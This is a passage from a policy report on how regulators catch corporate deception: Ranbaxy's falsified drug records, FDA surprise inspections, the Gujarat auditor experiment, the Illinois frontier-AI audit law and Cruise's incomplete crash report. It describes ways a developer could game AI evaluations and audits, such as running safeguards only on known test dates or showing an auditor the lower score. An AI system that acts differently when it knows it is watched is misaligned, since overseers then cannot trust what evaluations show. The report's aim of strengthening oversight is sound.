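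Thakur received about $48.6 million from a suit he filed against Ranbaxy in 2007 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep a share of what it recovers. He said the company's failure to fix the problems "left me with no choice", according to the Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013). One of his lawyers called him the original source of the information behind the government's earlier actions against Ranbaxy. Thakur had an advantage over any inspector because he could compare the company's internal files with what it had told regulators around the world. Even with his help, the government needed almost eight years to get a conviction.

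### What the data-integrity rules require

The FDA's manufacturing rules are meant to make this kind of fabrication difficult by controlling how a factory creates and keeps its records. The agency explained these rules at length in guidance it completed in 2018.

Suppose a technician is checking how much active ingredient a batch of tablets contains. They would usually use a chromatograph, which separates a mixture and draws a graph with a peak for each substance. The technician must log in under their own name, since with a shared password no one could tell who produced the result. They must record each step as they do it, and may not jot a reading on scrap paper and copy it into the official record later. The laboratory must keep the machine's original electronic file even if it also prints the graph, because the file includes the settings, and a dishonest technician can make an impurity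 seem to disappear by changing how the software measures its peak.

The laboratory must also keep the data from every test, including failures. FDA inspectors had found factories running unofficial "trial" tests and starting the official test only when they knew the sample would pass. A laboratory may disregard a failing result only after an investigation documents a scientific reason to do so.

The software must keep an audit trail, an automatic record of who created, changed or deleted data, and when. A correction adds an entry and leaves the old value readable. The people who run the tests should not have administrator rights, which would let them switch off the audit trail, reset the clock or delete files. Before the factory releases a batch, a separate quality department reviews the records, including the audit trail's entries on changes to important data. The factory must keep batch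 records for at least a year after the drug's expiry date.

The duty to keep every result may be the most useful part of this system for AI, because it would expose a developer that reported only its score from a weak harness. But the duty would be harder to enforce for AI. A drug's application lists the tests and methods the factory must use, so an inspector can see when a test is missing. AI developers change their tests often, and an inspector would first have to work out which runs were serious attempts to measure the model and which were just checks that the code worked.

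An audit trail also shows only what happened to the data inside the system. If someone types in an invented number at the right time and under their own name, the audit trail will show nothing suspicious, so an inspector has to look for the samples the number supposedly came from. At one Indian plant, according to Eban (2019), FDA investigators found perfect paperwork showing that the air, water and surfaces were free of microbes, but the samples did not exist.

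### Penalties that need no proof of harm

American law treats a drug as "adulterated" if the factory broke the manufacturing rules, even if the tablets are fine, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Ranbaxy's drugs had hurt anyone. The same principle applies to companies that obstruct inspectors or send the FDA unreliable data.

Since 2012 a drug has also counted as adulterated if its maker delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. Examples in the FDA's guidance include leaving an investigator waiting in a conference room, forbidding photographs, withholding records and stopping production during the visit. Unless the company has a reasonable explanation, the FDA can keep the factory's products out of the United States without finding anything wrong with them. The European courts reasoned similarly about E.ON's broken seal, but the American penalty could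 be much heavier. A factory that sells mainly to Americans could lose most of its business, whereas the European Commission's fines for obstruction are capped at 1 per cent of turnover.

A factory that admits inspectors promptly but shows them forged records has not obviously delayed or denied an inspection. The FDA has another sanction for this, the Application Integrity Policy, which it adopted in 1991 after a scandal in which generic drug companies bribed its reviewers and submitted false data. If the agency finds a pattern of untrue statements, or other misconduct that casts serious doubt on a company's data, it can stop reviewing that company's pending applications. To restart the reviews, the company must identify everything that went wrong, normally with the help of outside auditors, and show which data are still reliable.

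The FDA applied this policy to Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in February 2009, more than four years before the guilty plea. The delay mattered to Ranbaxy because the first company to challenge a brand's patent can get 180 days in which no other generic manufacturer may compete with it. For a popular medicine, that period can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In a court-approved settlement in 2012, Ranbaxy agreed to give up any such rights for three of its pending drugs.

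Stopping reviews puts the same pressure on a company as the refusal to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, but it is harder to escape with a false assurance like Audi's. Under the FDA's policy, outsiders must first check that the company's other data are sound.

These penalties are hard to use when patients depend on the drug. In 2008 the FDA exempted capsules of ganciclovir, an antiviral medicine, from its ban on Ranbaxy's products because no other company supplied the capsules to the American market. A manufacturer that knows it is the only supplier has less reason to fear a ban.

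### How factories prepared for inspectors

FDA investigators usually arrive at American drug factories unannounced. The FDA generally gave foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice, according to *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Sweeney (2025) reports in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* that the FDA gives notice to ensure that the right records and staff are available, and because investigators need time to get visas and arrange travel and access to the site.

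Altaf Lal, who took over the FDA's India office in 2013, found that factories were using the time before an inspection to prepare false records. Some had written instructions telling employees what to forge. The FDA also let the companies arrange its investigators' local travel. Eban reports that hotel staff passed on the investigators' itineraries, that executives at rival companies shared them in a WhatsApp group, and that factories treated the investigators to golf and trips to the Taj Mahal. Lal called this "regulatory tourism".

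In January 2014, at Lal's urging, the FDA cut the notice for inspections in India to one business day or less, and the American government began making the travel arrangements. Lal's colleague Atul Agrawal booked trips through the US embassy because staff in the FDA's own India office had been leaking plans to the industry.

The first visit, to a Ranbaxy plant in northern India, was planned for a Monday. Agrawal feared that the date had leaked and moved the visit to the day before. In the laboratory that Sunday morning, two investigators found dozens of workers preparing for Monday by backdating forms for staff training, laboratory analysis and cleaning. A notebook on one desk listed the documents they still had to forge. The FDA blocked the plant's drugs from the United States.

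If the investigators had arrived a day later, on Monday, they would probably have seen a complete set of records. A surprise visit depends on keeping the date secret within the regulator, and word of this one had apparently reached the factory through the usual channels.

During the Indian programme, the share of inspections that led to the FDA's most serious finding, "official action indicated", rose by almost 60 per cent, according to Eban. This is a relative increase, so a share of 10 per cent before the programme would have risen to about 16 per cent.

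The FDA let the programme lapse in August 2015 and went back to giving advance notice. The agency told GAO that the programme had lacked a proper protocol and evaluation criteria, and that it needed to analyse the data already collected. Eban points out that the FDA was also under political pressure to approve more low-cost drugs while the public was angry about the price of medicines. The FDA's explanation has some merit, as the programme's results are hard to interpret. But the agency could have written a protocol instead of letting the programme lapse, and it did not start another trial until 2022.

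### Finding more and changing behaviour

Unannounced inspections can uncover violations that a factory would otherwise have hidden. They can also deter violations, because factories can no longer tidy up before inspectors arrive. The first effect raises the number of serious findings and the second eventually lowers it, so the number alone is weak evidence of whether unannounced inspections work.

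Suppose 40 per cent of factories have serious violations, announced visits find them a quarter of the time, and surprise visits raise the detection rate to 40 per cent. After a few years, some factories would decide that following the rules is safer.

| Stage | Factories with serious violations | Chance that a visit finds them | Visits with a serious finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced visits | 40% | 25% | 10% |
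| First surprise visits | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| After factories adapt | 25% | 40% | 10% |

In the last row, inspectors report as many serious findings as they did at the start, although more than a third of the bad factories have improved. Someone who saw only the final column might conclude that surprise inspections had stopped working. The column would show the same decline if factories had merely become better at hiding violations from surprise inspectors.

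The Indian programme is fairly good evidence for the first effect, because investigators saw things, such as half-finished forgeries, that no factory would deliberately show them. The programme ran for less than two years, which gave factories little time to change, and the FDA had no separate measure of how they behaved when nobody was inspecting them.

American air pollution provides better evidence on behaviour. To save money, the EPA has allowed many monitors of fine particles to run only one day in six, on a schedule that it publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to estimate particle levels in the same places when the monitors were off, and found that the air was about 1.6 per cent dirtier than on monitored days. The gap came from temporary reductions when the monitors were on, and it was larger where pollution was high and the area risked breaking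 federal limits. On monitored days, cities were also more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less.

The average gap is small and could arise without anyone falsifying a reading. But the monitors' data made the air look cleaner than it was, and the reductions in pollution did not last. Zou could establish this only because the satellites measured pollution independently of the monitors. The nearest equivalent for a drug factory would be to buy its tablets from pharmacies and test them. Those tests would reveal weak or contaminated drugs, but they would not reveal invented records if the tablets were good.

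An AI developer that knows the test dates can do the same. Without lying, it could run all its safeguards during an evaluation and relax them afterwards to save on computing costs.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The Indian programme had no control group, so surprise may not be the only cause of the rise of almost 60 per cent. The first visit was to a Ranbaxy plant that had already shipped cholesterol tablets containing fragments of glass. If the FDA also chose other plants with known problems, it would have found a larger number of serious problems even with notice. Its investigators had also just learned how extensively Ranbaxy had lied, so they may have searched Indian records more carefully.

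These figures can vary a great deal depending on which factories the FDA chooses to inspect. GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) reports that 13 per cent of the FDA's drug inspections led to its most serious finding in the 2019 fiscal year and 30 per cent did in 2021, although the number of such findings had not increased. During the pandemic the FDA had postponed most routine inspections and concentrated on urgent cases, including factories it already suspected. The percentage fell back once routine inspections resumed.

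Counts of enforcement letters have similar problems. According to Rx-360's *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015* (2018), the FDA sent 50 warning letters about drug manufacturing in 2015. Of these, 27 went to American compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order, and 19 followed inspections abroad. The remaining four went to other drug factories in the United States. Foreign factories may well have been worse, but the FDA was also paying special attention to them and to compounding pharmacies.

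In March 2022 the FDA started a more careful trial in India and China. It planned about 250 unannounced inspections, which could still mean up to 72 hours' notice, and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice. It also planned to compare the costs and findings of the two groups and survey the investigators. By May 2024 it had begun 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. That left only 32 announced inspections for comparison.

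Even at full size, the trial could miss a large effect. Suppose 13 per cent of announced visits lead to a serious finding and surprise raises that share by 60 per cent, to about 21 per cent. With 250 visits in each group, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about two-thirds of the time. The trial also cannot fully separate the two effects of surprise. A factory that gets eight weeks' notice this year knows it might get none next year, so it may already have improved its record-keeping.

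### The 2025 expansion

In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories that make food, drugs and other medical products. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, said foreign companies had enjoyed a "double standard". The agency argued that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign factories had time to prepare. This suggests that many foreign factories prepare badly or have problems they can't hide. Because the comparison is between different factories, it does not show how many more deficiencies the FDA would find by inspecting without notice.

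The announcement also promised clearer rules for investigators on refusing hotels and transport from the companies they inspect. The FDA had already told GAO that it stopped involving factories in its travel arrangements after the first Indian programme, but if clearer rules were still needed, the practice may not have disappeared completely.

The agency has made more surprise visits since then. In August 2026, FDA (2026) reported that the unannounced share of its inspections had risen from 47 to 87 per cent in India and from 19 to 61 per cent in China. These figures don't cover what inspectors found, and as of early December 2026 the agency does not appear to have published a comparison of findings from announced and unannounced inspections. Such a comparison will become harder if nearly all Indian inspections are now unannounced, because the few factories that still get notice are probably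 unusual.

A rise in warning letters is also inconclusive. The law firm Reed Smith counts 82 more letters to the drug industry in fiscal year 2025 than in the year before, but the FDA sent over 60 of its letters on a single day in September, in a campaign against misleading advertisements. The number of drug inspections barely changed, at about 1,900.

### Cost

Surprise visits take more staff. Most foreign inspections used to need only one investigator, but the FDA decided to send two on each unannounced visit in its trial, for safety. If the number of investigators is fixed and everything else stays the same, the FDA can make only half as many visits. Each visit would then have to be twice as likely to find a serious violation to produce the same number of serious findings. The increase of almost 60 per cent in India would not be enough, since half as many visits with about 1.6 times the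 success rate would produce about a fifth fewer.

This calculation leaves out the change in factories' behaviour, which could easily be worth more than the lost findings. A factory with twelve weeks' notice can ignore the rules for most of the year. If inspectors might come on any day, it has to keep its records up to date all the time, even in years when nobody comes. A second investigator may also notice things the first would have missed. But a regulator with few inspectors has to choose between surprise and frequency, and the possibility of a surprise inspection does little to deter factories that are almost never inspected.

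The FDA has been short of inspectors for years. It made 621 inspections of foreign drug factories in the 2023 fiscal year, down 36 per cent from 2019. In June 2024, 51 of its drug investigator positions were vacant, including seven of nine in China and four of seven in India. Investigators who live in these countries are best placed to make surprise visits because they already have visas, which investigators travelling from the United States may need several months to get.

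An unannounced visit can also fail. In the first phase of the trial in India, one factory had gone out of business and another told investigators that it was not ready for an inspection. Twice the investigators found another country's regulator already there. These problems did little harm, because when investigators could not proceed, the FDA sent them to a different factory the next day. This suggests that the FDA's traditional worry about missing records and staff is manageable, at least in a country where it has other factories to visit nearby.

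Unannounced inspections do not remove the language barrier. FDA investigators have often relied on interpreters the factory provides, and cannot tell whether the translation is accurate or complete. An interpreter who works for the company can soften an awkward answer or warn a colleague about the next question. The FDA planned to test independent interpreters in China but, as of May 2024, had postponed the trial to focus on unannounced inspections.

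### Consent of the host country

American law does not require the FDA to notify foreign factories before inspecting them, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities*. But the agency has no legal power to enter a factory abroad, according to Claud and Dormer (2025), in *Commissioner Makary Renews Tough Talk About Instituting Unannounced Foreign Inspections*. It needs the cooperation of the company and, in practice, of the local government. China has delayed inspections by withholding visas, and its espionage and national security laws have made FDA staff more reluctant to work there.

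A host government may want to know about inspections in advance. In February 2014, a month after the surprise visits began in India, the FDA's commissioner and India's health minister signed a statement calling for Indian officials to accompany American investigators. FDAnews reported that the two sides still had to agree on how the FDA would notify Indian regulators. Local officials can help with access and may learn from the inspection, but each additional person who knows the date makes a leak more likely.

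The FDA makes up for its lack of legal power abroad by controlling access to the American market. A factory in China can lawfully turn FDA investigators away, but it then risks losing the right to sell its drugs in the United States. The AI Office may need similar leverage, because its inspection power covers only premises in the EU and most leading developers are based elsewhere.

Regulators can also use market access to enforce document requests, which are cheap and don't require investigators to get visas. Since 2012 the FDA has had the power to demand records from a drug factory before an inspection or instead of one. RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* reports that the agency sent warning letters to two Chinese makers of active ingredients that had refused such requests. However, the factory chooses and prepares what it sends,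 and no investigator is in the laboratory to notice people backdating the forms.

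## Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

A regulator with too few inspectors can make companies hire private auditors instead. Usually the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing a client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010. When the factories could neither choose nor pay their auditors, the auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but it lets the developers choose and pay their auditors.

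### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1995 farmers sued the state government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the High Court responded by creating India's first system of private environmental audits. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

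The rules looked strict. Auditors worked in teams of four with relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report and close a plant that filed no report.

The prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people in the industry said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The board trusted the reports so little that it gave them only a cursory review. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never acted on them.

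### What the researchers changed

The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
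- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

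Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had no warning, and the board never saw the results. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution at the plants again.

### Readings just below the limit

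Gujarat limits particulate matter in chimney gases to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met this limit, and 73 per cent of their readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of it. The colleges found only 19 per cent of readings in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Auditors had apparently made up passing readings that were high enough to look plausible. They also failed to identify some very clean plants, probably because inventing a figure was cheaper than measuring.

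Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

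Assuming, as in the last row, that auditors never reported a violation where there was none, the reform raised the chance that an auditor would report a real one from about one in three to more than four in five. Some reports were still false, and auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

Unsurprisingly, auditors go easy on clients who can dismiss them. But the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these same firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new system. This is encouraging for regulators, because changing an auditor's incentives is much easier than judging its character.

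### Less pollution, but only from the worst plants

Average pollution at plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

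The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because nearly all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from accurate reports. When the board's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power over 70 per cent of the time. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, it did so in fewer than one case in ten. Better audits raise the chance of detection in the deterrence condition, but this does little when the fine F is close to zero.

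The reform also made no clear difference to how many plants avoided the audit altogether. Between 26 and 36 per cent of plants in each group filed no report in a given year. The researchers suspect that these included especially dirty plants under the old system.

They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from cleaner air and water was $7,300. The cost includes pollution-control equipment but not the expense of running it.

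### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant in the new system got all parts of the package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The 473 plants were too few to split into enough groups to test the parts separately.

They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If a plant still chooses its auditor, a higher fee gives the auditor more money to hand back as a discount, and auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. If a regulator assigns auditors but lets the fee fall below the cost of the measurements, the auditors will skip them. If nobody checks the work, an auditor with a generous fixed fee can keep the money and invent the numbers. This reasoning is persuasive, but it comes from economic theory rather than from the experiment's results.

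When auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers introduced it for everyone in the new system at once, so something else that changed that season could explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after the colleges rechecked one of their clients. If that is right, rechecks may help even where companies still choose and pay their auditors.

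### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, which came in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants have paid a fixed fee. Neither auditors nor officials can influence the assignments, so there is one less reason to bribe officials.

J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would also be double-checked. Four years later, 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a follow-up by the organisation that helped fund the experiment, found that the on-site rechecks had not started. Officials were reviewing the reports themselves. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that the cause may have been a shortage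 of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

Gujarat therefore kept the measures that make auditors independent but left out the rechecks that catch them inventing data. Without rechecks, it also had no measure of accuracy to base bonuses on. Neither organisation reports how truthful the audits have been since 2015, so the 80 per cent fall in false reports is evidence for the full package but not for the version Gujarat adopted.

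Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme but did not adopt it. Neither had a group of private auditors, and national rules required plants only to certify their own compliance.

### Levels of assurance for AI

Frontier developers already hire outsiders to test particular models, but broader audits are rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information, including training processes, records of computer use and interviews with staff, to check developers' claims about safety and security. These audits would cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it is never released. Findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, for example after a major update.

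The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

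An audit feasible today could therefore miss deliberate fraud. Deeper access would help, since records of computer use might reveal a test that staff hadn't mentioned. But as long as auditors have to take some answers on trust, they also need the developer to fear the consequences of lying.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors in 2002, and call for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test models for developers and could gain business from wider auditing, but new ways of paying auditors and stricter oversight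 would not obviously benefit either organisation.

### Who chooses the auditor in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires audits of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois is the only one of the three states with AI safety laws to require audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that California and New York only ask large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks. In the EU, the Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

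From 2028, a developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law's main safety section. That section requires the developer, among other things, to follow its own published safety framework and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

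| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Fee | Negotiated | Fixed, later linked to accuracy | Negotiated, but not linked to findings |
| State certification of auditors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on repeat audits | Three years in a row | New draw each year | None |
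| Surprise rechecks | None | One reading in five | None |

Illinois's rules on certification and repeat audits are less demanding than Gujarat's were before the experiment. Illinois bans linking the auditor's fee to the findings, which stops a developer from paying extra for a clean report. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the work a reason to report favorably.

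The law gives auditors some reasons to be careful. The lead auditor must sign a report that lists the staff involved, any conflicts of interest, the methods and the kind of information reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted copy. In a small field, an auditor known for missing serious problems might lose credibility. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in a market with few auditors, but note that it has not been enough on its own to keep reporting reliable in American financial auditing and credit rating, which are also concentrated.

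During debate on the bill, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained that it would let his "next-door neighbor" act as an auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators then clarified who could serve as one. The final law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models. But it creates no body to certify that competence, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor qualifies.

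TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". This concern is reasonable where a framework contains vague promises, since two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company took "appropriate" precautions. A developer also writes its own framework, so it can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, could compare their readings with a legal limit in milligrams.

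### What happens if a developer deceives its auditor

Suppose a developer shows its auditor only the lower of two scores on a test for dangerous abilities. The Illinois law doesn't specifically make it an offence to mislead an auditor, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the company's framework, and it doesn't limit this to public statements. The attorney general could therefore argue that the ban covers what the developer told the auditor. The developer could reply that it spoke in good faith and that its statement was reasonable in the circumstances, which is a complete defence.

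Withholding documents is harder to punish. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the section on penalties doesn't mention denial of access. The attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit without those documents was not the audit the law requires.

The state might also never hear about the deception. The only place the law requires auditors to report obstruction is the audit report, which goes to the developer. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send that copy to the state. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see it. The developer must justify redactions on grounds such as trade secrets or security, but officials cannot easily check those grounds without seeing what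 was removed. Volkswagen's monitor, by contrast, could take suspicions of fraud directly to prosecutors.

The law also lets developers restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on company premises. These restrictions protect secrets that a thief or a foreign government might want, but they leave the auditor with little proof of what the company showed them. This is the opposite of Sanchirico's advice on who should keep notes. A third party could hold a sealed copy of everything the auditor saw.

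The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If breaking its own framework counts as a developer's first violation and lying about it as the second, F is $1 million and O is $3 million. With p at 0.8 as before, the state would need to catch only 20 per cent of lies. But the developer could also lose customers over a damaging audit report. Adding a $100 million loss to F raises the required detection rate to about 78 per cent, because the fine for lying is then small compared with what the developer might lose by being honest.

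### Adapting the Gujarat reforms

Illinois could choose the auditors itself without much new money. Large developers must already pay a share of what it costs the state to administer the act. The legislature could add audit fees to that charge and let the state emergency management agency, which receives the reports, appoint the auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, and longer assignments would probably suit audits of AI companies.

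Rechecks would be feasible for some parts of an AI audit. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests and compare the scores, provided it could confirm that it had the same version of the model. A judgement about whether managers took a warning seriously would be harder to recheck. Paying auditors for accuracy would be riskier, because there is often no independent measurement of the truth, and auditors might earn the bonus by guessing what the second team would conclude.

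### Too few auditors

The main practical objection is that few people are both qualified to audit a frontier developer and independent of the industry. Random assignment does little good if there are only two or three candidates, and an auditor with so few possible clients would be reluctant to offend any of them. Waiting periods between industry and auditing jobs would make the shortage worse. Gujarat had an advantage because 42 certified audit firms were already working there in the first year of the study, while the two states without such firms did not adopt the reforms.

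One reply is that much of the work does not require rare skills. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of a model's behaviour, of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. Testing a model requires safety specialists, who are scarce. Ordinary computer-security auditors can do much of the work of checking access controls and incident logs, and auditors have established methods for checking whether a committee approved a release. The Illinois audit consists largely of this kind of checking, and audit firms can hire specialists for the rest.

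Better pay may also attract more auditors. In Gujarat, the fee covered the cost of the work, and more firms volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed. But these firms were already trained, so the experiment provides little evidence about how quickly a new profession can grow. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation, legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, and joint teams from several organisations, but warn that rapid growth could lower quality.

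Developers could also set up internal audit departments that report to the board of directors. Gomez and colleagues expect internal auditors to have wider and more continuous access than most outsiders, and think they would complement external checks. Internal auditors could preserve records and find problems early, which would give an outside auditor more to examine. But they would still work for the developer, so a regulator would have little reason to accept their conclusions unchecked.

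If qualified auditors remain scarce, a state could begin by appointing one joint team to audit every large developer in turn. This might be manageable with so few developers, and none of them could dismiss the team for an unfavourable report. But a single team's mistakes would affect every audit, so the state would still need someone else to recheck a sample of the team's work.

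## Cruise: an AI developer penalised for an incomplete crash report

Companies that make self-driving cars were among the first AI developers with a legal duty to report accidents. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, when one hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. The next day, Cruise sent a federal agency a video of the whole crash. But Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging when they briefed the agency, and the company's first two written reports left it out.

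### What Cruise knew

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver struck a woman at a crossing and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision from the side and did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) and reaching 7 miles per hour. The Nissan's driver fled.

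Cruise (2024) later published a review of its conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm's lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. They found that an engineer had worked out what happened by 3:45 a.m. and posted it in a chat channel with 77 employees. Staff discussed it at a meeting of more than 100 people at 6 a.m., and senior leaders discussed it at another meeting at 6:45 a.m. By then employees had a link to a 45-second video that showed the dragging.

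Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car and didn't mention the Nissan. They decided not to correct the company's public statement, which left out the dragging. Well into the afternoon, press officers were still telling reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman.

### What Cruise told each authority

Cruise planned to play the full video to officials and wait for questions. Before the first federal briefing, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", according to a colleague's notes. The team prepared an answer in case the agency asked about it. During the meeting, the video kept cutting out because of an engineer's home internet connection. NHTSA's officials did not see the second movement or ask about it, and nobody from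 Cruise brought it up.

Half an hour later, Cruise briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who were there told Quinn Emanuel that they had played the full version, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the engineer's computer could not determine which version was shown. Both sides agree that Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging.

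| Authority | What Cruise told it on 3 October | When it first got or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Played a faulty video and did not mention the dragging | That afternoon |
| California DMV | Played a disputed video and did not mention the dragging | 13 October at the latest |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi services | Described the crash by telephone without the dragging | 19 October |
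| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Played the full video and confirmed the dragging when asked | That afternoon |

The meeting with the city departments suggests that the plan could have worked. The video played properly, and officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Two Cruise employees there also saw the video for the first time, and one compared the moment the car moved again to a "jolt of lightning".

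No technical problem explains the omission from the written reports. NHTSA requires a report within a day of a serious crash and an update on the tenth day, and its form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. He sent it for approval to two lawyers who knew that the car had moved again. One of them had some wording changed, but nobody added the second movement to the report.

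For the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the crash, particularly the woman's condition. One replied, "Unfortunately no." He meant only that he had no medical news, but the paralegal thought he meant there was no news about the crash either. The paralegal told NHTSA that there were no updates, and no lawyer checked the report. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

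### The fines and the permit

| Authority and date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits | Unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information |
| CPUC, June 2024 | $112,500 | 15 days without a full account |
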